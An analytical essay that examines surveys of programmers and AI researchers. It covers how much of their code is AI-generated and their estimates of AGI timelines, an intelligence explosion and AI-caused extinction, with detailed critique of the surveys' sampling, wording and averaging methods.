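Web developers similarly estimated that AI generated 56% of their code in 2026, up from 28% a year earlier, according to *The Hype Meets the Data* (2026), a blog post on a survey of 7,258 of them. All these figures are based on people's own estimates. Researchers at the Complexity Science Hub in Vienna instead examined code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, and found that AI assistance in new American Python code rose from about 5% in 2022 to 29% by late 2024. Buntz (2026) describes the study in *How developers and engineers are learning to work with AI*. The measures are too different to combine into one curve, but they all show an increase.

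ITmedia reports that a quarter of developers with at least six years' experience had agents generate more than 80% of their code, compared with 18% of those with one or two years. Experienced programmers may be better at describing a task precisely and spotting mistakes in the result, in which case some of the extra automation still depends on human skill.

Programmers have been slower to let AI check code than to let it write code. In mid-2026, 50% were willing to let AI write the code for an application's main logic, up from 18% a year earlier, but only 43% would leave code review entirely to AI. Debugging, or finding out why a program doesn't work as intended, is closer to the investigative work in research, and 54% were not yet ready to delegate it. ITmedia notes that this figure was 76% a year earlier.

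## AI engineers' estimates of catastrophe in 2023

In 2023, the venture capital firm Amplify Partners asked people who build products with AI for their p(doom), and the average answer was about 40%. AI Impacts' surveys of AI researchers have found a median of about 5% for human extinction. Comparing these figures exaggerates how much more pessimistic AI engineers are than researchers, because the 40% is probably a mean rather than a median, and respondents had to decide for themselves what "doom" meant.

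### Who answered

Amplify launched the survey in September 2023 and had 841 responses by 9 October. Of the respondents, 18% were software engineers, 18% had the title of AI engineer, 14% were data engineers, 14% data scientists and 12% machine-learning engineers. Of those with at least ten years' software experience, 38% had worked with AI for less than three years and 20% for less than one. Wu (2023) recalls in *AI Engineer Summit 2023* that most people at the conference where Amplify presented its early results were software engineers trying to move into AI. The sample is therefore better evidence about programmers than about AI researchers, though only about programmers who had chosen to work with AI.

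The survey was opt-in. Barr Yaron of Amplify offered respondents a chance to win one of four $100 gift cards in her invitation, *We're running a survey about AI engineering*. Latent Space, a podcast for AI engineers, also asked listeners to help the survey reach 1,000 respondents in the notes to its episode *Swyx on Software 3.0 and the Rise of the AI Engineer*. Yaron's invitation mentioned models, tools and evaluation but not catastrophe, so strong views about doom probably didn't draw people to the survey.

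The conference organisers hand-picked 500 attendees from more than ten times as many applicants, according to Yan (2023), in *Reflections on AI Engineer Summit 2023*. At least 341 of the 841 survey respondents were not among them, but many probably followed the same podcasts and people online as the attendees.

It is hard to tell which way this skewed the answers. People who think AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to build products with it, which would make the sample less worried than programmers in general. But people who expect AI to become extremely powerful are more likely to move into the field, and they may also take the risk of catastrophe more seriously.

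### An undefined doom

Techopedia's *AI Engineers Think There is a 40% Chance AI Kills Humanity* quotes an analysis in which Amplify acknowledged that it had not defined p(doom) or given a time horizon. The article doesn't give the exact wording of the question, the answer format or the number of people who answered. If all 841 participants did, sampling error would rarely move the average by more than two or three percentage points, so the lack of a definition is a much bigger problem.

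Some people use "doom" to mean extinction, while others include any future in which humanity permanently loses control. One person's estimate can vary widely depending on the definition. Techopedia reports that Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's language model alignment team, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would somehow irreversibly mess up its future within a decade of building powerful AI. Amplify's question didn't define the term, so he could reasonably have answered it with either number.

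The time horizon matters as much. Someone who thinks the risk is a constant 1% a year should answer about 10% for the next decade and about 40% for the next fifty years, so two respondents with the same beliefs could have given answers 30 points apart by assuming different horizons.

### How an average can reach 40%

Techopedia calls the 40% an average without specifying a mean or a median. Amplify reported that 12% of respondents saw no chance of doom and fewer than 1% were certain of it. A majority answered below 50%, and most answered above 1%. The median therefore lies between 1% and 50%, so it could be 40%. But the 40% is more likely a mean, because *The 2025 AI Engineering Report* (Yaron, 2025) described the result of another question that asked for a percentage as "the average or the mean guess".

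If the 40% is a mean, very different sets of answers could have produced it. The three invented sets below all roughly fit Amplify's description.

| Invented answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 12% of people answer 0% and 88% answer 45% | 40% | 45% |
| Ten people answer 0%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 20%, 70%, 85%, 90% and 95% | 40% | 20% |
| 12% of people answer 0%, 39% answer 2% and 49% answer 80% | 40% | 2% |

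In the first set, the mean is a fair guide to what most people think. In the second, nobody answered anywhere near 40%. Six of the ten people answered 20% or less, and the other four raised the mean to twice the median. If those four had each answered 50%, the mean would be 26% and the median would still be 20%. The third set is unrealistic, but it shows how little the published figures rule out.

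AI researchers' answers show the same effect. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* reports that researchers surveyed in 2022 gave extremely bad outcomes a mean probability of 14% and a median of 5%. About 9% of the researchers put the probability at 50% or more, which accounts for at least 4.5 of the 14 points. If Amplify's 40% is a mean, it should be compared with the researchers' mean, not their median. The AI engineers' average would then be about three times the researchers', not eight times.

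Some respondents may also have answered 50% to mean "I don't know", which could have raised the average. This can explain only part of the result, because Amplify's figures show that a majority answered below 50%. Even if almost half answered exactly 50%, they would have contributed only about 25 of the mean's 40 points, and the remaining respondents would have had to average about 30%.

The answer format could have had a similar effect. Amplify used SurveyMonkey, an online service that lets organisers offer a slider, a list of ranges or a box for typing a number. Suppose Maya, who puts the chance of catastrophe at about 5%, saw a slider that started at 50%. She might have stopped at 15% because the starting point made low numbers feel extreme. A slider that started at zero would have lowered answers instead, and some of the 12% who answered "no chance" might have left it there. With ranges,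 the average would depend on the number that Amplify assigned to each. If Maya ticked 1% to 49% and Amplify used the midpoint, her 5% would count as 25%.

Still, the AI engineers' median was probably above the researchers' 5%. If it had been 5%, the lower half of respondents could have added at most 2.5 points to the mean, and the upper half would have had to average at least 75%. The sample would then have been split between people who were almost unworried and people who thought doom very likely. Unless the answer format badly distorted the results, the typical respondent probably gave a probability in the tens of per cent. Some of the remaining gap could be due to the question's wording, since "doom" can cover more than extinction.

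The shares are more reliable than the average because they do not depend on how Amplify combined the answers. A majority of those who answered thought doom less likely than not, but about 88% would not rule it out, which is good evidence that AI engineers in 2023 generally gave it some chance. The 40% average does not mean that 40% of them expected a catastrophe, and it can't be compared directly with the 19% of JetBrains' respondents who worried about hostile AGI.

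### The mood of 2023, and whether people were joking

Amplify asked its question when AI catastrophe was in the news. In March 2023, thousands of people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In May, hundreds of AI scientists and executives signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A programmer who had just moved into AI might have had little basis for an estimate other than the numbers well-known people had given.

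But an average of 40% is higher than many of those numbers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the best-known people to warn about AI, has estimated a 10% to 20% chance of human extinction. Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. It is more likely that many of the programmers gave a quick answer to a vague question than that the group, many of them new to AI, had thought the matter through and was on average at least twice as pessimistic as Hinton.

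Respondents' everyday work also suggested little preoccupation with catastrophe. Yan found that few people at the conference were concerned about guardrails and moderation, which are checks on what an AI system produces. In Amplify's early results, the biggest difficulties in deploying AI were evaluating its output and paying to run it. Engineers could still have had a high p(doom), because someone can fear future superintelligence without fearing the customer-service assistant they are building.

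Some respondents may have treated the question as a joke. Techopedia describes p(doom) as a term that had moved beyond message-board jokes, but AI engineers were still joking about superintelligence in 2025. That year, Yaron hosted a quiz, AI Engineer's *Frontier Feud* (2025), at another conference for AI engineers. One team was named after Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment about a future superintelligence that punishes people who did not help to create it. Yaron also presented the 2025 survey's speculative questions under the heading "other fun stuff".

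Fewer than 1% of respondents gave the most obvious joke answer, 100%, so it added less than one point to the mean. Joke answers such as 99% would be harder to detect. Some of the 12% who answered "no chance" may have been mocking the question rather than estimating a probability, which would have lowered the mean. Without any of the "no chance" answers, the mean would have been about 45%.

### How the figure reached the press

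Techopedia appears to have been the only news site to report the 40%, in an article from late December 2023. The article first mentions the dismissal and return of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which had raised questions about safety the month before. But at least 841 people had responded to the survey before the dismissal, so they cannot have been reacting to it.

Amplify had summarised the results as "There is no consensus". Techopedia quoted this, but its headline presented the varied answers as a single belief shared by AI engineers. The article also attributes the 40% to "the average AI engineer", as if it were a typical answer. Amplify had left doom undefined, but Techopedia's headline specified that AI "kills humanity".

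The article's summary mistakenly states that most AI engineers believe there is a "less than zero probability" that AI will destroy the world. Probabilities cannot be negative, so the writer presumably meant "greater than zero", which matches the 88%.

Techopedia then compared the engineers with staff at Conjecture, a British company that works on AI safety. In an internal survey, Conjecture's staff put the chance of extinction from advanced AI at 80%, including 70% from AI getting out of control. People often join such a company because they are worried about AI, so survey results depend a lot on who is asked.

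### The 2025 and 2026 surveys did not repeat the question

Amplify published no p(doom) result from its 2025 or 2026 survey and appears not to have asked the question again. The 2025 edition had 500 respondents, many of them from that year's conference audience. Its questions about the future included what share of young Americans would have an AI boyfriend or girlfriend (the mean guess was 26%) and whether the transformer, today's main type of AI model, would still dominate in 2030.

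The 2026 edition, *The 2026 State of AI Engineering* (Yaron, 2026), had 1,048 respondents. Founders and chief technology officers were the largest group, at 23%, followed by AI engineers at 19%. Another 9% were product managers, so some respondents were probably not programmers. Even if Amplify had repeated the p(doom) question, a change in the average could have come from the change in sample.

Amplify did ask about AGI in its 2026 survey. Notion's *We surveyed over 1,000 engineers building with AI*, a report on the survey by one of the firm's partners, says that 67% agreed that a leading AI company would declare AGI within five years, while 14% disagreed and 19% were unsure. Yaron stressed that the question concerned "the press release, not the achievement". A programmer who thinks AGI is a century away could agree because they expect a company to exaggerate, so the share who expected real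 AGI within five years was probably below 67%.

Respondents were slightly more confident about AI's role in research. 71% expected AI to generate novel research within five years, and only 12% disagreed. Notion's commentary refers to "AI-generated AI research ideas", which suggests the statement was about research on AI itself. If so, most respondents expected AI to contribute to work that could start an intelligence explosion. But ideas are only one part of research, and half the respondents disagreed that even software engineering was "a solved problem".

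## Web developers on extinction and AGI in 2025 and 2026

Amplify appears to have dropped its question about doom after 2023. Web developers rated statements about extinction and AGI in Devographics' *State of AI 2025* survey, which had over 4,000 participants. Sacha Greif, who runs the survey, reports in *What Web Developers Really Think About AI in 2025* (2025) that most were neutral about whether AI poses an existential risk, "with a slight bias towards optimism", and that opinion was split on whether AGI would arrive within ten years. In the second edition, published in May 2026, nearly half of the 7,258 respondents named job loss as one of the AI risks that concerned them most, but the published summaries give no results for extinction or AGI.

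### Most respondents were neutral about existential risk

The 2025 survey was opt-in and ran from 10 February to 10 March. In the eighth of nine sections, respondents rated six statements on a five-point agreement scale. The first four were about AI's place in their work, their productivity, developers' skills and job security. The fifth was "AI poses an existential risk to humanity", and the sixth was about AGI. Respondents could skip any statement or add a comment.

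Greif gave no percentages for the fifth statement, but his description limits what they could have been. If more than half of respondents chose "neutral" and more disagreed than agreed, fewer than 25% agreed. But he may have meant only that "neutral" was the most popular of the five answers, in which case as few as 21% could have chosen it and almost 40% could have agreed. Either way, most of the web developers surveyed did not agree that AI poses an existential risk.

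Respondents seem to have leaned less strongly towards disagreement than in JetBrains' 2023 survey, where more than twice as many developers rejected the worry about hostile AGI as shared it. This could be due to the wording. An existential risk usually means a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. AI might create one by helping terrorists design a virus, without being hostile or even especially intelligent. The statement also leaves the size of the risk unspecified, so Maya could again reasonably agree or disagree.

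As in JetBrains' survey, some of the neutral answers probably meant "I don't know", though perhaps fewer than usual, because people with no opinion could skip the statement.

The survey's tone may not have encouraged respondents to think much about their answers. Devographics introduced it by wondering whether the robot uprising would come before *GTA 6*, a long-delayed video game. Greif later wrote that he had never expected to ask web developers about the end of humanity.

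### Respondents complained that AGI was poorly defined

The sixth statement was "We will reach AGI ('real', thinking artificial intelligence) within the next 10 years". Many respondents pointed out that AGI isn't well defined, and Greif agreed.

The explanation in brackets probably made the problem worse. Most definitions of AGI describe what a machine can do, but this one also concerns whether it really thinks. A developer might expect AI to do every office job by 2035 and still disagree, because they believe a computer can only imitate thought. Another who believes that chatbots already think might not know how to answer a question about when "real" AI will arrive. Some of the split could therefore come from people who make the same forecast but disagree about what thought is. AI Impacts largely avoids this problem because it defines HLMI by the tasks machines can do.

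The result is still weak evidence that developers had come to expect AGI sooner. In Packt's 2018 survey, 47% expected it within 30 years, or by 2048, while Devographics' respondents were divided over whether it would arrive by 2035. If "split" means that nearly as many agreed as disagreed, this would be a large change in seven years. But Packt didn't define AGI, the samples differ, and a split could also mean that 30% agreed, 35% were neutral and 35% disagreed.

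### Job loss topped the list of risks in 2026

Greif acknowledged that the first edition had mostly left out ethics and AI's effect on the environment, and asked readers how to cover them. In 2026, respondents chose the general AI risks and issues that concerned them most. Job displacement came first, feared by nearly half of respondents, according to the security news site CyberMaterial. Military use followed with 45% and environmental impact with 40%, according to *54% AI-Generated and Climbing*, an episode of Bos and Tolinski's podcast for web developers (2026). These shares add up to more than 130%, so respondents could choose more than one risk.

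Before turning to rising costs, the podcast's hosts mention two more risks: negative effects on people's thinking and what the automatic transcript records as "AI Scott takeover". The second was most likely "AI slop takeover", meaning a flood of low-quality AI-generated content, since the software inserted "Scott", Tolinski's first name, in place of other words throughout the transcript. If it did refer to machines taking control, it apparently ranked below environmental impact.

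None of the summaries mentions extinction, superintelligence or loss of control as an option. In *The Most Concerning AI Risk of 2026* (Greif, 2026), Greif says "not so fast" to dismissing the "few lone voices warning us about Skynet", but the dangers he then describes are job loss, military use and environmental damage. He also writes that developers tend to care more about their next line of code than about doomsday predictions. If extinction had been on the list and scored highly, he would probably have mentioned it here.

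If extinction was not on the list, its absence from the results is almost no evidence of how many developers worry about it, because people rarely write in an answer that isn't listed, even when it applies to them. Another question in the survey shows how much the list matters. The share of respondents who used AI for code review rose from 8% at most in 2025 to 68% in 2026. Bos and Tolinski found this rise hard to believe, and guessed that in 2025 respondents could mention code review only by writing it in.

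As in Stack Overflow's 2018 question, some respondents who feared catastrophe may also have chosen other options, especially military use. Military use had an advantage in 2026 because the Pentagon's use of AI was in the news while the survey was open, as Greif notes. News about an AI escaping human control might have given superintelligence a similar advantage.

Environmental impact is the only one of these risks with a published breakdown by group. *The Hype Meets the Data* reports that 58% of women and non-binary respondents were concerned about it, compared with 37% of men. The overall figure was 40%, which implies that only about one respondent in seven was a woman or non-binary. In a sample with as many women and non-binary people as men, the figure would have been about 48%, roughly the same as for job loss. The ranking thus depends partly on who answered, and a risk such as extinction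 could also move up or down with a different mix of respondents.

### Why respondents feared for their jobs

Commenters described several threats to jobs that don't require superintelligence. Many of the comments about job loss concerned employers' beliefs about AI rather than its abilities. Greif paraphrases one commenter as saying that you can be fired even if AI can't do your job, as long as your boss thinks it can. CyberMaterial reports that several respondents made the same point. Others expected companies to spend money on AI instead of training junior staff, and one had already lost a job as a designer and web developer.

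Fearing job loss is also different from expecting it. Devographics' State of Devs, a broader survey of developers' lives and careers, ran from July to September 2026. *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* (2026), an article on the French site Developpez.com, reports that about 26% of respondents thought they would probably have to change careers within five years for reasons beyond their control, while half thought it unlikely. These reasons need not involve AI, so the share who expected AI to end their careers was presumably lower. Even 26% is well below the share of web developers who had named job displacement as a leading concern a few months earlier. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that many of those who worried about job loss did not expect to lose their own careers.

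### Use of AI rose sharply between the two editions

In 2025, 13% of respondents generated more than half of their code with AI. A year later, 63% did, and 27% generated at least 90% of their code with AI. In the conference talk *The State of AI for Web Development*, Greif (2026) said that the chart of AI-generated code had "pretty much flipped". He has given both 54% and 56% as the new average share of code generated with AI.

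| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of code generated by AI | 28% | 54% or 56% |
| Generate more than half of their code with AI | 13% | 63% |
| Use AI "constantly" to write or revise code | 11% | 21% |
| Agree that AI tools are integral to their workflow | 59% | 74% |
| Say that AI tools have made them more productive | 59% | 64% |
| Average happiness with AI, out of five | 3.3 | 3.4 |
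| AI poses an existential risk | Mostly neutral, leaning slightly towards disagreement | No result in the summaries |
| AGI within ten years | Split | No result in the summaries |

The 2026 survey repeated at least four of the six statements from 2025, including the one about job security. Devographics may have dropped the other two, or the people who summarised the results may have left them out as less interesting. Either way, the summaries can't show whether concern about extinction rose as developers came to rely on AI.

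The other attitudes in the table changed much less than behaviour did. The share of developers who generated most of their code with AI rose almost fivefold, but average happiness with AI rose by only a tenth of a point. People may adopt a tool because their employer or competitors give them little choice, so a large increase in use can happen without a large change in what developers think about AI or superintelligence.

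### Did heavier users worry more?

The summaries don't break down the answers on extinction or AGI by how much respondents used AI. The closest comparison is in FindTube's *This Chart Scares Me* (2026), the transcript of a video tour of the 2026 results. Respondents who generated more of their code with AI trusted its output more and agreed less that relying on AI would make developers less skilled. Those who generated all their code with AI typically rewrote 13% of it, compared with an average of 61% among all respondents in 2025.

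The comparison doesn't show whether heavy users are equally relaxed about extinction. Developers who use AI all day have a reason to deny that it makes developers less skilled, because admitting it would mean criticising their own habits. That reason doesn't apply to the question of whether a future superintelligence could be dangerous.

Heavy use of AI may make developers more likely to agree with the statement about AGI and less likely to agree with the one about existential risk. In JetBrains' 2026 survey, developers who often used coding agents were more likely to expect AI to replace programmers completely, so they may also expect AGI sooner. But people who use AI every day without disaster may find it less frightening. Heavy use also exposes developers to AI's mistakes, which could make them doubt that AGI is near. CyberMaterial reports that 64% of respondents in 2026 named false or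 inaccurate output as a problem.

Experience complicates the comparison. The average share of AI-generated code fell from 63% among developers with less than five years' experience to 51% among more senior ones, according to FindTube. If heavy users turned out to be more worried about extinction, the reason might be that they are younger. (JetBrains found the opposite pattern for code written by agents, where experienced developers were the heavier users, so it isn't even clear which way this would distort the result.)

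An analyst could answer at least part of the question with the 2025 data. Devographics offers the full dataset free on request. It includes responses to the opinion statements and how much code each person generated with AI. About 520 of the 4,000 respondents generated more than half of their code with AI. If nearly all of them rated the statement about existential risk, a gap of more than about five percentage points between them and the rest would probably not be due to chance. An analyst could also compare people with similar experience and count how many respondents both expected AGI and considered AI an existential risk.

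### An AI survey attracts people interested in AI

In a passage quoted in beSpacific's *State of Web Dev AI survey* (2026), Greif acknowledges that developers who already use and care about AI are probably more likely to fill in a survey about it. Devographics also invited people who did not use AI, but they had less reason to answer questions about models and coding assistants.

This probably makes AI use look more common than it is among web developers in general. The same bias affected both editions, so it is unlikely to explain most of the change between them. The 2026 sample was less than twice as large as the 2025 sample but had roughly nine times as many people who generated most of their code with AI.

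The effect on views about extinction is harder to predict, because strong critics of AI may have been as keen to answer as enthusiasts. Developers who find the subject boring might have chosen "neutral" more often if they had answered, so web developers in general may be even less decided about existential risk than the sample was.

The 2025 sample was also 90% male and 77% white, according to WeAreDevelopers (2025), a developer community. Of the respondents, 19% were from the United States and another 25% were from Germany, France, Poland or the United Kingdom. The results therefore provide little evidence about developers in India or China.

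State of Devs offers a partial check on the bias towards AI enthusiasts, because it was not specifically about AI. Of the 4,866 people who gave their general view of AI, 50% were positive and 11% neutral. *« C'est une période incertaine pour les développeurs »* puts the negative share at 42%, but its own counts give 39%. About twice as many people were 100% negative (314) as 100% positive (150). Respondents were rating AI as a whole, so the critics may have been thinking of layoffs, copyright or bad code rather than extinction.

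## The AI Impacts surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers about superintelligence in detail in 2016, 2022 and 2023, keeping most of its questions almost unchanged. Most organisers of programmer surveys asked about it once and never published a repeat. In 2023, the median AI researcher surveyed gave the argument for an intelligence explosion about an even chance of being right. Depending on the question's wording, the median probability given for human extinction or a similarly bad outcome was 5% or 10%, and between 38% and 51% of respondents put it at 10% or more.

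AI Impacts based its definition of HLMI on the one Müller and Bostrom had used in 2012 and 2013, but set a higher bar by requiring machines to carry out every task rather than most professions. Researchers should therefore expect HLMI later, and the median answer to the most similar question in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) was 2057, compared with 2040 in the earlier poll.

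### Who answered

AI Impacts invited people who had recently published at two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, to take its 2016 and 2022 surveys. For the 2023 survey, it added three more conferences and a journal.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Researchers contacted | 1,634 | About 4,271 | 18,459 |
| Responses | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |

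Grace and colleagues published the fullest account of the last two surveys in October 2025, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*. Before the main 2023 survey, they offered $50 to one small group of researchers and nothing to another. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so they offered the money to everyone. Respondents from the four new venues gave almost the same forecasts as those from the original two, and their 50% dates for HLMI were only about three months apart. The wider pool therefore probably does not explain why opinions changed after 2022.

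Each respondent received a random selection of the questions. In 2023, 1,714 people answered the question about the date of HLMI, but only 299 rated the argument for an intelligence explosion. The smaller groups are still random samples of the respondents, but a percentage based on 299 answers could easily be off by five points by chance.

Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, ran a fourth in 2024, but its results do not appear to have been published. In July 2025, she replied to AlexChalk's forum thread *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that they should be out soon. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which she wrote after the 2023 paper appeared in the journal, still describes them as "coming soon". The latest published results from the series are therefore three years old.

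### How hundreds of forecasts become one date

In 2023, AI Impacts estimated a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2047. The analysts calculated that year from all the respondents' answers in several steps, so no respondent necessarily gave it.

Each researcher gave three pairs of years and probabilities. Among researchers who were given the probabilities and asked for the years, the median answers were a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 50 years. The analysts then drew a smooth, rising curve as close as possible to each researcher's three points, which gave them that researcher's probability for every year. They took the mean of all the researchers' probabilities for each year, and this mean reached 50% in 2047.

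The analysts used gamma distributions, curves with only two adjustable numbers, which usually can't pass exactly through three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but whose fitted curve gave it 99.98%. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the curves fitted extremely badly. But replacing them with curves that matched every answer exactly hardly changed the combined forecast, presumably because many of the errors cancelled out.

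The choice between the mean and the median matters more. For the next few decades, a confident minority of researchers raises the mean well above the median. For distant years, the mean falls below the median. If a fifth of researchers think HLMI will never arrive and the rest are certain that it will have arrived by 2100, then from 2100 on the mean would be 80% and the median 100%.

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
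|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of HLMI | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| 50% chance of HLMI | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| 10% chance of full automation of occupations | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| 50% chance of full automation of occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The 50% date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then came 13 years closer in little more than a year. ChatGPT was released between the last two surveys, and the rapid progress had probably impressed researchers. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler, Anderljung et al., 2022) also reports a 50% date of 2060 from a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, although it used a different definition. The stability before 2022 is therefore unlikely to be due to who happened to answer AI Impacts' surveys.

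Forecasts also varied with where researchers had studied. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016, researchers who had been undergraduates in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America expected it in 74. In 2023, researchers who had studied in Asia expected it 11 years earlier than other respondents did. A difference between programmers and researchers could therefore partly reflect which countries the two samples came from.

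### Why two similar questions gave dates 69 years apart

In 2023, AI Impacts asked a separate group of 774 researchers about the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. As a group, they gave it a 50% chance of happening by 2116, 69 years later than the equivalent date for HLMI.

The two answers are hard to reconcile. A surgeon's job is made up of tasks, so machines that outperformed people at every task should also be able to outperform surgeons, and full automation of occupations should come no later than HLMI. Both questions were about when automation would be feasible, not when employers would adopt it, and both excluded jobs such as jury service, where being human is an advantage in itself.

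The gap between the forecasts for HLMI and full automation appears in the researchers' own answers, so it is not a product of the curves. According to Adamczewski, researchers who were asked how many years it would take to reach an even chance of each gave a median of 20 years for HLMI and 70 for full automation. Others, who were asked for probabilities by particular dates, gave a median of 50% for HLMI within 40 years, but only 10% for full automation within 50.

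Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they suggest several possible ones, including in their 2024 preprint. Only the question about HLMI told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents may also have thought of occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. Or they may have overlooked the instruction about feasibility and imagined how long society would take to replace every worker.

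The most convincing explanation is the order of the questions. Before the question about all occupations, respondents estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They also had to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about everything a surgeon does may find full automation much harder to imagine than someone asked about "every task" in the abstract. The assumption about disruption doesn't seem to explain most of the gap, because respondents would have to expect a disaster that set science back by decades. AI Impacts could test the effect of order by asking some respondents about all occupations without mentioning particular ones first.

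(The occupations that respondents most often named as among the last to go were in computing and mathematics, a category that includes their own work and programming.)

Other forecasts from the same survey were also inconsistent. The researchers thought there was an even chance that AI would be able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Yet they expected HLMI in 24 years, and HLMI would have to be better than people at every task, including mathematics. Different people answered the two questions, so individual respondents may not have contradicted themselves.

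Adamczewski recommends combining the answers about tasks and occupations, with equal weight for each, and using the median instead of the mean. This gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. With a combined forecast, nobody can choose whichever date suits their argument. Adamczewski found that, of seven academic articles that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the date for HLMI and one gave both. But 2073 is a compromise between two inconsistent sets of answers, and there is no reason to think the truth lies halfway between them.

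The range of opinion may be more informative than any single date. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of researchers put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%.

AI Impacts also used a less direct method, asking researchers how long they had worked in their area of AI and what fraction of the distance to human-level ability the area had covered in that time. If progress continued at the same pace, the median area would reach human level in 19 years. This is much closer to the forecast for HLMI than to the one for occupations, but it only weakly supports the earlier date, because AI could reach human level in many areas of research and still fall short at some tasks.

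### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

AI Impacts asked about an intelligence explosion in three ways. One group of researchers read a short version of the argument for one and rated how likely it was to be broadly correct. The argument is that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself. Within five years, this feedback loop could make progress more than ten times as fast. The table combines results from Grace and colleagues' 2016 survey and AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* and *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*.

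| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

The median answer in 2022 and 2023 was "about even chance", but in 2023 more respondents considered the argument unlikely to be correct (47%) than likely (29%). The share who considered it likely shows no clear trend. It was 29% in 2016, 33% in 2022 and 29% in 2023, and differences of this size could easily be due to chance.

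The argument is only that progress *could* become ten times as fast, so a researcher might agree with it without expecting that to happen. It is also conditional on AI doing nearly all research, and someone who doubted that this would ever happen could still agree with the rest.

Two other groups had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point. One estimated the chance that technological improvement would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold. The other estimated the chance that machines would become "vastly better than humans at all professions".

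| Median probability, assuming HLMI exists | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 2 years | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Dramatically faster technological progress within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 2 years | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Machines vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% |

The medians barely changed in seven years, even though AI changed enormously. Researchers generally expected the world to change faster within a few decades of HLMI, but few expected a sudden jump. In 2016, three-quarters of respondents put the chance of vastly better machines within two years of HLMI at 25% or less.

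Progress could also speed up without an intelligence explosion. If machines could do every researcher's job cheaply, companies could run millions of copies, and technology might advance ten times as fast even if none of the copies was more intelligent than a person. This may be why respondents thought faster progress within thirty years was more likely than vastly better machines.

The 60% might also overstate the respondents' median probability for superintelligence alone, because AI Impacts explained "vastly better" as vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper. A machine that only matched the best humans would count if it cost a thousandth as much to employ, but it would not be superintelligent. The median for superintelligence was 75% in Müller and Bostrom's poll, but their question required machines to surpass people in most professions, not all.

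The 60% figure assumes that HLMI already exists, so it isn't the overall chance researchers gave superintelligence. A researcher might give HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and, once it exists, a 60% chance of vastly better machines within thirty years. If the date HLMI arrives doesn't affect what follows, this researcher should give vastly better machines at least a 30% chance by 2077. The corresponding figure for 2049, two years after 2047, is at least 5%.

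Grace and colleagues reasonably conclude that the median participant did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought there was a substantial chance of one. Most researchers did not dismiss the idea, since only 23% gave the argument for it a 20% or lower chance of being correct.

### Extinction and other outcomes

In 2023, 2,704 researchers divided 100% probability among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". 68% considered good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but 48% of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

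Respondents also answered one of three questions specifically about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The results varied with the wording.

| What the 2023 respondents estimated | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI has extremely bad long-run effects, such as extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |
| Advances in AI cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16% | 47% |
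| Advances in AI cause extinction or disempowerment within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14% | 41% |
| Human inability to control AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19% | 51% |

Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control should be no more likely than extinction from AI for any reason. Yet respondents gave it a higher median probability. The same thing happened in 2022, which makes chance a less likely explanation. AI Impacts suggests that respondents may have found a specific story more believable than a general one, a known error in judging probabilities.

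The answers to the two questions differed less than the medians suggest. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump straight from 5% to 10%. For loss of control, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, so the median was 10%. For extinction from any cause, 47% gave at least 10%, so the median was 5%. The medians could have been equal if a few percent of respondents had answered differently.

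The mean of 9% for extremely bad effects is also well below the means for the other questions, possibly because having to divide 100% among five outcomes reminded respondents of the less extreme ones. Respondents to the extinction questions saw only one outcome and a blank space for a number.

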